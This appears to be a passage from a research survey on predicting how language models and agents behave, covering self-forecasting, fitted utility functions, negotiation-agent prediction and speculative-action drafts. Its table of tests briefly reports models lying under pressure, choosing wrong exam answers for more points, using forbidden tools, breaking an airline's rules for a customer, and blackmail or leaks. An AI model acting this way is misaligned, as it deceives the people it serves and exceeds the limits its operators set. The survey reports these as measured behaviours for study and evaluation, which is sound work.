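A predictor who knows the average bias can add 19 points to every forecast made from a description. This improves the forecasts' average level but not their poor ranking of conditions, and it doesn't help with a model that answers 0% to everything. Asking the model about AI agents in general works better, because it removes much of the bias and is at least as accurate.

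### Training on the record changes the behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on its own record can make its forecasts much better, but it can also change the decisions being forecast, because the same weights produce both. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to forecast how often they would answer "yes" to families of questions about their behaviour and views. They then measured the models again and checked the forecasts on 40 categories left out of training. The score was based on how much more often a model affirmed a behaviour when doing so meant answering "yes" rather than "no".

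| Model | Correlation with own behaviour before training | Correlation with own behaviour after training | Correlation of new forecasts with old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The problem is clearest in Qwen. After training, its forecasts matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Training it again on the new behaviour could change that behaviour again. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, so its forecasts matched both the old and the new.

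A predictor could avoid this by training a copy instead of the target. The target would then still behave as it did in the record, so the relevant score would be the fit with the old behaviour. But the skill was narrow. Training on rates did not consistently improve results on the four main tests the researchers used to compare models before and after training, and training on single responses improved models' predictions of single responses but not their general self-reports.

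### Where pooled records fail

The other models' average works well when models find the same situations difficult or tempting. The results for each test show how much that varies:

| What the test measures | Other models' average | Target's own forecast, exact questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong exam answer for more points | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Exam accuracy | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.73 | 0.20 |
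| Abandoning correct answers | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Handing an airline customer to human staff | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Blackmail, leaks and similar acts | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | −0.09 | 0.11 |

Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the behaviour is specific to each model as

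1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation with the other models' average and c is the noise ceiling. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, for instance, 44% of the measurable variation would be specific to the model. The estimate is about 4% for exam accuracy and 97% for breaking the airline's rules, though it depends on which other models are in the pool.

In the airline test, the model plays a customer-service agent with a policy of about 1,300 words and tools that can change entries in a reservation database. A simulated customer asks for something the policy forbids and keeps insisting. The software doesn't block the forbidden change, so whether it happens depends on the model. Some models gave in on one kind of request and others on a different kind, so an average over models doesn't predict what a particular model will do.

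The −0.09 is uncertain because the final test had only seven tasks per model, with eight runs each. With eight runs, the measured rate for a task whose true rate is 50% has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. On the tuning tasks, the same average scored 0.32. No other method did well on the final tasks either. The best, the average of other models' forecasts of themselves, reached 0.24, and the analyst who read the target's record scored −0.12. For an agent like this, a predictor would probably have to run the target itself.

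### Fitting a utility function to choices

Another kind of record is a model's choices between pairs of options. If the choices follow a consistent ranking, a predictor can work out the ranking from some pairs and use it to forecast others. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each model had to pick the outcome it preferred from each pair it was shown, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and showed each pair in both orders.

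They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome, meaning how much the chooser values it, as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1 and the means differ by 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time. If the means differ by 3, it should do so 98% of the time.

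The fitted function is useful to a predictor because it is compact. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the function needs only 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. Collecting the data can still take many model calls. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used the same method on 144 scenarios and asked about every pair ten times, which took 102,960 calls. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the number of calls by choosing pairs that looked close in value and involved outcomes they had compared less often.

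To test the fit, researchers hold back some pairs and check whether the function gives more than 50% probability to the outcome the model chose more often. Mazeika and colleagues find that this accuracy rises steadily with model size. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a later replication across 28 combinations of model and subject area, each with 136 to 168 outcomes. The fitted functions correctly predicted over 85% of the held-out pairs in every combination, while random guessing would get about half.

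That figure is for the model's usual preference, which is easier to predict than a single reply. A single reply can also depend on the order of the options. When two outcomes were close in value, GPT-4o often picked "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders made their functions fit better. But a predictor who knows which order the target will see shouldn't average. If the target always picks "A" in such cases, its reply is completely predictable, but the averaged function gives each outcome 50%.

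Accuracy also falls when the question is less like those used for fitting. In one test, the researchers asked which painting the model would save from a burning museum, without listing the options. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with 85% on pairs, because there were more than two possible answers. Actions may be even harder to predict. When Blandfort and Pawar described a situation as a conflict between two values and asked how often the target would put one first, the answers correlated at only 0.09 with its behaviour.

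The method also assumes that one ranking underlies all the choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. In the car dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete to save a male executive, and the executive to save an old woman, but the old woman to save the athlete. No Thurstonian function can produce this loop, because the outcome with the higher mean must win more than half the time.

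Their statistical test also looks for a milder inconsistency than loops. If a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time, assuming one ranking and the same kind of noise for every item. In nearly every case, the models fell short of this more than chance would explain. The test is less decisive against the function that Mazeika and colleagues used, because that function gives each outcome its own variance and can therefore produce some of these shortfalls, though not loops.

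Chawla and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it drew one of several rankings each time it answered. Suppose it uses three rankings equally often: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. No single ranking matches all three of these preferences, so a predictor that uses only one will be right at most 56% of the time, averaged across the three pairs. Using all three rankings raises that limit to 67%, but no higher, because the predictor can't determine which ranking the next run will use.

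When the team held back whole pairs, the mixture of rankings predicted them at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for populations and jokes. The team measured squared error, so the results don't translate into a percentage of correct forecasts. They note that correlated noise could produce similar patterns without several rankings.

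These findings are compatible with 85% accuracy on held-out pairs. After controls for wording and order, the average shortfall beyond chance was mostly between 1 and 9 percentage points, so a single ranking can be wrong about some choices and still predict most of them. Loops also seem to be rarer in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues found them in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models they tested, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

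Amounts of money are harder to fit with a single utility function than rankings are. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, then $10 should be the fair payment for swapping them. The models' estimates were too inconsistent for one function to reproduce. The models were judging on someone else's behalf, so the result doesn't directly concern their own choices. But it is a reason to check stated prices against actual offers before using them to forecast what an agent will accept.

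## Predicting a negotiating agent from a few games

A trader who meets an unfamiliar agent usually can't run it and may not know how other models handled the same deal, but may have seen the agent trade before. Shapira and colleagues measured how useful those earlier games are. Their predictor had only the public moves and messages, plus up to 16 complete games the same agent had already played. With 16 games, it ranked offers by how likely the agent was to accept them, reaching an AUC of 0.83 in one type of game and 0.85 in another. Its language models had only 1.2 to 2.6 billion parameters, yet it beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model that the researchers asked for the forecast directly.

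Older research on opponent modelling often starts with a list of possible agent types and updates the probability of each type after every move. This works if the opponent matches a type on the list, but an agent built from a language model, a long prompt and some fixed rules may not resemble any of them.

### The two games

In the bargaining game, two agents divide a sum of money. One proposes a split and adds a message in ordinary language. The other either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next proposal. Each agent has a discount factor of 1 or less that multiplies its payoff for every round that passes, so delay usually reduces what it receives. With a factor of 0.9, an agent that turns down $4,600 needs more than $5,111 in the next round to come out ahead.

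In the negotiation game, a seller and a buyer haggle over one item. If it is worth $8,000 to the seller and $15,000 to the buyer, any price in between benefits both, but in many games neither side knows what the item is worth to the other. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, refuse it and continue if rounds remain, or walk away with no gain. The study counts walking away as a refusal. In one version, the item is worth more to the seller than to the buyer, so no price can benefit both.

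In both games, the predictor predicts whether the target will accept the current offer and what the target will offer next. The predictor never sees either player's private figures.

### Training on models, testing on student agents

The training data came from an earlier tournament in which 13 models from six companies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2, played one another. All had the same instructions. They played over 60,000 games and made about 197,000 decisions to accept or refuse.

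The test agents came from a university hackathon in December 2025, where 34 teams competed for a $2,000 prize. Students built the agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash or its Lite version and revised them between stages. The researchers treated each version as a separate agent, for a total of 91. The dataset covers 4,921 games and 11,341 decisions.

This is a harder test than holding back some games from the tournament, because the training agents differed only in their underlying model, while the test agents differed mainly in the software around it. Gemini 2.5 was also not among the 13 training models.

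### How the predictor works

Suppose the target has just received an offer of 42% of $10,000 in round 4 of 12. The predictor records this situation as one row of a table, using three kinds of information.

It starts with the state of the game, which takes 24 columns in bargaining. These include the round number, the sum at stake, the discount factors if they are public, the current offer, and the offers and replies from up to five earlier rounds.

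Next, a small program called a sentence encoder turns the text of the current round's messages into 384 numbers that represent their general meaning. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then reduces these to the five combinations that capture the most variation.

The third part uses a small language model, which the researchers call the observer. They tested Google's Gemma-2-2B, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, all without further training. The observer receives the public state of the game and the dialogue in a prompt that stops where it would write "accept" or "reject". The predictor uses the observer's hidden state from layers 60% to 90% of the way through the network, rather than the word the observer favours. The hidden state is the long list of numbers that the network passes from one layer to the next.

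Another set of columns identifies the agent that made each decision. Without these columns, the predictor couldn't distinguish the target's past decisions from those of the 13 training models. If most models accept 42% at this stage but the target has refused similar offers before, the predictor can use those refusals only if their rows are labeled as the target's.

The rows then go to TabPFN, a neural network for tables. Its developers trained it on a huge number of artificial tables, so it can estimate the label of a new row from a set of labelled ones without retraining. Here the labelled rows are up to 3,000 decisions by the training models, plus every decision from the target's earlier games. TabPFN outputs a probability that the target will accept. For the second task, it estimates the next offer instead, and the observer's prompt stops where the observer would write an amount.

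### Accept or refuse

The table gives the AUC on the student agents, using the observer that did best after 16 games (Gemma in bargaining and Qwen in negotiation).

| Earlier games seen | Bargaining | Negotiation | Negotiation, Gemini asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

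Without earlier games from the target, the predictor can rely only on how the 13 training models behaved. This works well in negotiation, probably because many negotiation games had a single round, in which an agent has little reason to refuse a profitable price or accept a losing one. In bargaining, the decision depends more on how long an agent is willing to hold out, which varies between agents.

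The earlier games also provide more evidence in bargaining than in negotiation. The student agents made about three accept-or-refuse decisions per bargaining game and 1.3 per negotiation game, so 16 games provide roughly 48 decisions in bargaining and 21 in negotiation.

After 16 games, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.770 in bargaining and 0.785 in negotiation. The same table method without the observer scored 0.791 and 0.803, and the full method scored 0.831 and 0.852. The full method therefore led Gemini by 0.061 in bargaining and 0.067 in negotiation, and the table method alone accounted for about 0.02 of each lead.

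The observer's contribution looks larger when measured with only the best of the three models. Gemma improved on the table method by 4.0 points in bargaining but only 2.3 in negotiation, and Llama improved on it by 2.1 in bargaining. The negotiation gain is smaller still when the baseline is the game state alone, without the text or identity columns, which scored 0.827 and beat the fuller table without the observer. Adding the hidden state to this baseline gained about one point with Gemma or Llama and nearly four with Qwen.

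### The size of the next offer

For offers, the researchers use R², which compares the squared errors of the forecasts with those from always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − forecast)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and a forecaster who always names the average scores 0. Anyone who does worse than that gets a negative score. These are the median scores across agents after 16 games:

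| Method | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Table method without the observer | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Table method with Gemma as observer | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash asked directly | −0.3 | 0.51 |

In bargaining, adding the observer's hidden state reduced the typical error on a $10,000 split from $552 to $473, or 14%. Both figures are for a predictor that has seen 16 games, so the improvement comes from the observer rather than from more games. In negotiation, the observer did not clearly improve predictions, because the target's earlier prices already predicted its next price well.

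Gemini's forecasts in bargaining were less accurate than always predicting the average. Shapira and colleagues argue that a language model writes a number digit by digit and tends to produce a plausible number rather than a careful estimate.

The scores exclude opening offers, agents with fewer than 30 later offers, and agents whose offers hardly varied, which left 78 agents in bargaining and 20 in negotiation. The scores are medians because forecasts for a few agents were wildly wrong. Someone facing one of those agents would get much worse forecasts than the table suggests.

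### What carries the prediction

The researchers removed one part of the information at a time to find out which parts mattered, using Gemma as the observer and 16 earlier games. The table gives the AUC for accept-or-refuse decisions.

| Information used | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.831 | 0.826 |
| Without the text columns | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| Without the hidden state | 0.791 | 0.803 |
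| Without the agent's identity | 0.779 | 0.817 |
| Without the game state | 0.778 | 0.615 |
| Identity alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The game state matters most, especially in negotiation, where predictions without it are not much better than chance. In bargaining, the observer can partly replace the game state because its prompt describes the same public facts in words. But a small language model's hidden state seems to be a poor substitute for exact prices and valuations.

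Predictions from identity alone score an AUC of exactly 0.5, like any base-rate guess, because the study calculates AUC separately for each agent. Knowing that an agent is generally stubborn therefore doesn't help. Removing identity still lowers the score by five points in bargaining, which suggests that the predictor learns something about how each agent responds to particular offers. The evidence is mixed in negotiation, where removing identity from the full method lowers the score by one point, but predictions from the game state scored 0.827 without identity and 0.779 with it.

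The text columns add almost nothing once the hidden state is included. The observer has read the same messages along with the state of the game, so its hidden state can represent what a message means for the particular offer. A sentence encoder, by contrast, gives "this is my final offer" the same embedding in round 2 as in round 11.

The observer's own answer is a poor predictor of the target's decision. Ranking offers by the probability that Gemma gave to "accept" produced an AUC of 0.55 in bargaining and 0.40 in negotiation. An AUC below 0.5 means that Gemma tended to give "accept" a higher probability for offers that the target refused. Llama did about as badly. Qwen reached 0.61 and 0.72, but its hidden state still predicted the target's decisions better than its answer did.

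The difference makes sense because Gemma's answer is a single number that reflects what a small model would do, and the target is a different agent. The hidden state holds many more features of the situation, and TabPFN can learn from thousands of real decisions which of them predict acceptance. With the game state already in the table, adding Gemma's answer raised the AUC in bargaining from 0.756 to 0.767, while adding its hidden state instead raised it to 0.793. Adding both was no better than adding the hidden state alone.

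### Why the larger model did worse

Gemini 2.5 Flash lost this comparison even though it is much larger than any of the observers, had the target's earlier games in its prompt, and belongs to the same family as the models inside the student agents. Shapira and colleagues say it lost because it had to compress all the evidence into one answer and couldn't easily combine the target's few games with thousands of decisions by other agents.

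The main test can't separate these reasons, because Gemini never received any of the training models' decisions. Gemini also ran with its reasoning switched off. To check whether the lack of reasoning was the problem, the researchers repeated the test on five agents per game, allowing up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning per forecast.

| Game and number of earlier games | Gemini without reasoning | Gemini with reasoning | Table method with observer |
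|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, 0 | 0.628 | 0.656 | 0.672 |
| Bargaining, 8 | 0.792 | 0.860 | 0.857 |
| Bargaining, 16 | 0.733 | 0.806 | 0.881 |
| Negotiation, 0 | 0.492 | 0.700 | 0.623 |
| Negotiation, 8 | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.771 |
| Negotiation, 16 | 0.720 | 0.642 | 0.750 |

Reasoning clearly helped in bargaining, where it halved the gap at 16 games and closed it at eight games. The main results therefore probably understate how well a directly prompted model can do in that game.

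The pilot fits better with the explanation that Gemini lost because a language model has trouble turning many examples into one forecast than with the explanation that it lacked other agents' decisions. Lacking those decisions should hurt Gemini most when there are no earlier games by the target, since it then has no examples at all. Yet with reasoning on, Gemini nearly matched the table method in bargaining at that point and beat it in negotiation. It fell behind after 16 games, when both methods had the same record of the target. Between 0 and 16 games, the table method gained 21 points in bargaining and 13 in negotiation, while Gemini with reasoning gained 15 in bargaining and lost 6 in negotiation.

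Five agents are too few to settle the question. The scores vary a lot, and the table method did much worse on these five than on the full set. The pilot's 4,010 calls cost about $31, mostly for reasoning tokens. The researchers didn't do the full run, which would have cost an estimated $235. They also didn't test a stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, or give Gemini a sample of the training decisions.

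The table method takes little compute by comparison. Running all three observers on about 200,000 decisions took around 80 hours on a single graphics card, or 1.4 seconds per decision. TabPFN then needed 10 to 30 seconds for each batch of up to 500 forecasts. Neither step requires a call to the target.

### What the scores leave open

The share of correct forecasts depends on how often the target accepts as well as on the AUC, so an AUC of 0.83 doesn't mean that 83% of forecasts are right. Suppose the predictor's scores for accepted and refused offers form two bell curves of equal width. If the target accepts half of all offers, the best possible accuracy at that AUC is about 75%. If it accepts one offer in ten, the best possible accuracy is about 91%, barely above the 90% from always predicting refusal.

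It is also unclear how much the predictions could still improve, because the study didn't rerun the agents from identical positions to measure how often they repeat their own decisions.

The method needs a large set of decisions by other agents in the same kind of game. The tournament provided this because it used the same rules as the hackathon, with fixed turns and a single sum or price to agree on. A real purchase may also involve delivery dates, warranties and competing sellers, and few traders have thousands of labelled decisions from comparable deals. The target agent can also change, and the study doesn't show how well games from before an update predict decisions after it, because it treated each revised agent as new.

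A smaller record may be enough when the target is a plain model instead of a custom-built agent. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos studied seven frontier models in game-theory scenarios. They needed only 5 to 10 scenarios per model to forecast its behaviour in others, with an average R² of 0.51 and a maximum of 0.70. They also found that telling models to be "rational" shifted different model families in opposite directions. Someone who knows an agent's prompt but not its model could therefore get even the direction of the prompt's effect wrong.

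## Small models trained to imitate an agent's actions

Engineers can save time by predicting an agent's next action. An agent chooses an action, waits for the result and only then starts on the next one, so long tasks are slow. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) puts a chess game between two models at about an hour. A fast model can guess the next action so that the software starts work on it while the agent is still reasoning. If the guess is wrong, the software discards the work, so engineers limit the method to actions they can undo. They publish how often the guesses were right, which shows how well a fast model can predict a slower one.

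The highest rates of correct prediction come from small models trained on the target's own past actions. In *LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters correctly predicted 64% to 75% of the next actions of an agent built on a model about fifty times larger, but only on the kind of task it had trained on.

### Guessing one token at a time

The method grew out of speculative decoding, which speeds up a single reply. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, and the target model checks them all in one pass. The software keeps the draft's tokens before the first one the target rejects, and the target supplies the next token.

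At temperature zero, the target accepts a token if it would have picked the same one. Above zero, the standard rule compares probabilities. If the draft gives token x a probability of q(x) and the target gives it p(x), the target accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). The overall chance of acceptance is

Σ min(p(x), q(x))

After rejecting a token, the software draws a replacement from those to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the target model did. The finished text then follows the target model's probabilities exactly.

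Above temperature zero, this acceptance probability does not measure how often the draft predicts the target's choice. If a draft gives A and B 0.5 each, the target that chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% accepts 0.5 + 0.3 = 80% of the draft's tokens, but no forecast of its choice can be right more than 70% of the time. A draft with exactly the target's probabilities has every token accepted, but its guesses would match an independent run only 58% of the time. The rates differ because an accepted guess becomes the target's choice, while a forecast has to match a choice the target makes separately.

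If the target accepts each token with probability p, independently of the others, a round with k guesses produces an average of

1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ

tokens. Xu and colleagues credit this formula to Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023). With p = 0.8 and four guesses, the target produces about 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one.

### From tokens to whole actions

A tool call with its arguments can easily take 20 tokens. A draft model that matches each token 95% of the time, independently, gets the whole call right only 36% of the time. At 98% per token, it gets 67% of calls right. In speculative decoding, the target model replaces each wrong token, so the draft model always continues from correct text. These corrections aren't available when the draft model has to predict the whole action in advance.

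A high token acceptance rate in speculative decoding is poor evidence that the draft model could forecast the target's actions before the target has reasoned. During speculative decoding, the draft model has all of the target's reasoning available when the tool call begins, but an earlier forecast has to be made without that text.

Whole actions are easier to match in one respect, because different texts can express the same action. Xu and colleagues compare the tool's name and its arguments after putting the arguments in a fixed order, so differences in layout don't count. Their draft model also doesn't have to imitate the target's reasoning or style.

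### A draft trained on the target's decisions

The main model that *LEAP* tries to predict is Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on. The researchers ran it on training tasks, recorded each situation and the action it took, and discarded the reasoning. This gave them between 932 and 1,254 examples for each of four benchmarks. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-0.6B on each benchmark's examples, which took minutes on one GPU. These small models answer without reasoning.

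What the draft had to predict depended on the benchmark:

- **OpenAGI:** the name of the next tool in a plan, out of 14, or a signal that the plan is complete.
- **TaskBench:** the next call to an everyday service with all its arguments, such as a passport application for Germany, or the same kind of stop signal.
- **τ²-bench:** the next call to one of 44 telecom-support tools, with all its arguments.
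- **BFCL:** the next group of function calls, in the right order and with all arguments, or the decision to stop and reply to the user.

The table gives the agreement rate with the target on tasks outside the training set.

| Benchmark | 0.6B draft, untrained | 0.6B draft, trained | 32B target without reasoning | 32B target rerun with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI | 12.8% | 75.0% | 76.6% | 97.3% |
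| TaskBench | 25.0% | 75.2% | 84.8% | 96.9% |
| τ²-bench | 8.0% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 65.0% |
| BFCL | 2.0% | 66.7% | 62.6% | 91.9% |

The standard errors for the trained draft range from 3 to 6 percentage points. The largest is for BFCL, because its 99 test decisions come from only ten tasks.

The study doesn't report the accuracy of a base-rate guess, but its counts give a rough estimate for two benchmarks. Every OpenAGI test plan ended with the stop signal, so always guessing "stop" would be right on about 24% of decisions. On BFCL, always guessing that the agent will reply to the user would be right 36% of the time. The trained draft easily beats both. Its BFCL score depends heavily on those replies, though, since it predicted 97% of them but predicted the exact calls only 49% of the time when the target called functions instead.

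The untrained draft did worse than these guesses, partly because much of its output was unusable. On TaskBench, only 64% of its answers had a valid format, so some of the improvement from training came from learning the format.

On the two planning benchmarks, the 32B model run without reasoning predicted the decisions it makes with reasoning at least as well as the trained draft did. On τ²-bench, which tests customer support, it was 21 points worse than the draft. Support work requires applying a policy to a particular case, and skipping the reasoning often changes the decision. The draft also skips the reasoning, but it learned from decisions that the 32B model had reached by reasoning.

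The draft can come from a different model family than the target. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-4-31B as the target and the same small Qwen models as drafts. The 0.6B draft's decisions matched Gemma's about 80% of the time on each of the two planning benchmarks, 73% on τ²-bench and 64% on BFCL.

### The 65% on τ²-bench

On τ²-bench, the draft matched the target's recorded decisions 63.7% of the time, and a rerun of the target matched them 65.0% of the time. The researchers recorded those decisions by sampling the target once per situation at temperature 0.6. For the rerun, they ran the target three times at temperature zero and took its most common decision. The 65.0% therefore doesn't measure how well the target predicts itself at the same setting.

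Larger drafts beat the score of the target's own temperature-zero run, so that score isn't a noise ceiling either. A draft with 1.7 billion parameters reached 68.1%, and one with 4 billion reached 69.5%. The best possible forecast of a decision sampled at temperature 0.6 is the most common decision at that temperature, which a temperature-zero run may not produce. Suppose the target can open its reasoning in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first always leads to a refund, and the other two always lead to a refusal. A temperature-zero run uses the first opening and gives the refund every time, but 60% of sampled runs end in a refusal. A draft trained on sampled decisions can learn to predict the refusal.

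The researchers would have needed many samples from each situation at temperature 0.6 to find the real ceiling. In the speed tests, the target ran at temperature zero, and the draft's first guess was right in 64% of rounds. When the researchers reran the same tasks at that temperature with the target alone, it repeated every decision. A full simulation under identical conditions would therefore have been right every time.

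### How often an agent repeats itself

That perfect repetition depended on the server handling one request at a time. The speculative system sends the target several requests at once, which changes the rounding and sometimes the decision. Xu and colleagues counted the tasks on which two runs made identical decisions from start to finish:

| Benchmark | Average steps per task | Target alone, two runs | Target alone and speculative system | Speculative system, two runs |
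|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI | 4.2 | 100% | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| TaskBench | 5.0 | 100% | 82.8% | 81.7% |
| τ²-bench | 13.9 | 100% | 1.3% | 45.0% |
| BFCL | 10.1 | 100% | 34.2% | 60.0% |

Longer tasks have more decisions that could differ. If decisions repeat independently, the 1.3% on τ²-bench corresponds to about a 73% chance that each decision repeats, and the 95.5% on OpenAGI to about 99%.

On τ²-bench, two runs of the speculative system matched each other far more often than either matched the target running alone, so much of the difference must be systematic. A predictor who copies the target's server conditions should therefore do better than one who runs the same model on an otherwise idle machine. When the researchers made the server check one request at a time, 8 of 20 τ²-bench tasks matched the target running alone, up from none. They couldn't identify the cause of the remaining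 differences.

Whether a task passed or failed was much more stable than the decisions leading to that result. Almost every τ²-bench task went differently at some step, but 37 of 40 still received the same pass or fail mark.

Other agents vary in how consistently they take the same actions when a task is repeated. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports five runs on each of 20 questions. The table shows the average number of different action sequences in the five runs, where 1.0 means all five were the same.

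| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Gemini at first gave identical sequences in over 99% of runs, even at a temperature of 0.7. The service didn't fully apply the temperature until the researchers also set a second option, which excludes unlikely tokens. A customer who measures consistency through such a service may be measuring it at a different temperature from the one they chose.

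In Yagubyan's tests of office agents, 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps. A predictor that can wait until an agent has taken those steps may avoid much of the uncertainty these differences cause.

### What the draft learns

A draft model could do well by memorizing common action sequences or by learning how the target model decides. Xu and colleagues separated the 40 OpenAGI test tasks whose action sequence also appeared in training from the 23 whose sequence didn't.

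| Predictor on OpenAGI | Sequence seen in training | Sequence not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Trained draft, main version | 82.2% | 64.5% |
| Same draft, trained for longer | 86.4% | 63.2% |
| Same longer recipe, a quarter of the examples | 74.7% | 66.7% |
| 32B target without reasoning | 76.6% | 76.4% |

The 32B model scored the same on seen and unseen sequences, so the unseen ones weren't inherently harder. More training and more examples mostly helped the draft model reproduce sequences from its training data. On new sequences, the large model without reasoning scored about 12 points higher than the draft model. But the draft model doesn't depend entirely on repetition. It reached 75.2% on TaskBench, where no test task shared its sequence of tools with a training task.

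Training a draft model on one kind of task barely helps it predict the target's decisions on another. The draft trained on TaskBench agreed with the target on 23.3% of OpenAGI decisions, compared with 13.3% for an untrained draft. The draft trained on OpenAGI agreed on 29.6% of TaskBench decisions, compared with 25.3% for an untrained one. These are the two planning benchmarks, and they resemble each other most. Between the others, a trained draft was generally no better than an untrained one. Anyone training an imitation of Qwen3-32B therefore needs records from the kind of task they want to predict.

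The records also have to come from the target, because correct actions are a poor substitute for the actions it actually takes. When other drafts were trained on the benchmarks' official correct answers, agreement with the target fell from 75.2% to 69.9% on TaskBench and from 66.7% to 50.5% on BFCL. In the 63 BFCL situations where the target called functions, the draft trained on correct answers wrongly predicted 26 times that the target would stop and reply, compared with three times for the draft trained on the target's actions. The official answers also led through different situations and grouped function calls differently than the target did, so the labels may not account for the whole drop.

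A modest record of the agent's actions is enough to get most of the benefit. In one experiment, researchers started with an untrained draft model and retrained it as the agent worked. On OpenAGI, the draft model's agreement with the agent reached 53% after 25 tasks, 67% after 75 and 74% after 250. On τ²-bench, it rose from 8% to 34% after 10 tasks, 58% after 20 and 66% after 60.

Giving the draft model the target's reasoning from earlier steps raised agreement on unseen OpenAGI sequences by at most 2.5 points and left the overall rate unchanged. At least on simple plans, an outsider who sees only an agent's actions may be able to predict them almost as well as one who also sees its reasoning about past steps.

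### Predictors without training

Off-the-shelf models do much worse at predicting full actions, even when they are far larger than 0.6 billion parameters. The highest published rates also come with extra guesses. Ye and colleagues report up to 55% accuracy for chess, where GPT-5 with low reasoning effort predicted the moves of GPT-5 with high effort. The predictor had three guesses per move, and the 54.7% is the share of moves that matched any of them, from five runs of 30 steps. Their theoretical model treats guesses as independent, so that k of them succeed with probability

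1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Under that model, 54.7% with three guesses implies about 23% with one. The real figure for the first guess is probably higher, because the predictor listed its guesses in order of confidence. In an online shop, where the predictor also had to guess what the customer would ask next, 22% to 38% of the agent's calls were predictable.

In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a predictor a record of the agent's past instead of retraining it. GPT-4.1-mini had to predict the exact next action of GPT-5-mini on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on shopping sites, forums and other websites. They scored only actions that read information, since the software couldn't safely start any others early. The predictor was right 19.8% of the time without a memory, and 23.7% of the time with examples from similar past tasks and a record of its own earlier mistakes. On VisualWebArena,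 whose tasks also involve images, the best memory setup raised accuracy from 12.5% to 17.4%.

These gains are much smaller than the 50 points or more that training added in *LEAP*, but the tasks are very different. A web agent has to click one of many numbered elements, and the numbers change from page to page. Li and colleagues list these changing numbers among the main remaining obstacles. Nobody has tested a trained draft and a memory on the same agent, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the method.

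Agents were easier to predict when they succeeded. Without a memory, the predictor matched 24.9% of actions on WebArena tasks that the agent completed and 16.9% on tasks it failed. Similarly, Yagubyan found that agents whose tool sequences varied little between runs were correct 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest. Agents probably make more unusual choices when they are failing, which makes it harder to use predictions to prevent failures.

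Shell commands are even harder to predict. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, without training it for the task, to predict the commands of agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A single guess matched the agent's next action 11.0% of the time. With 32 guesses, at least one matched 23.7% of the time.

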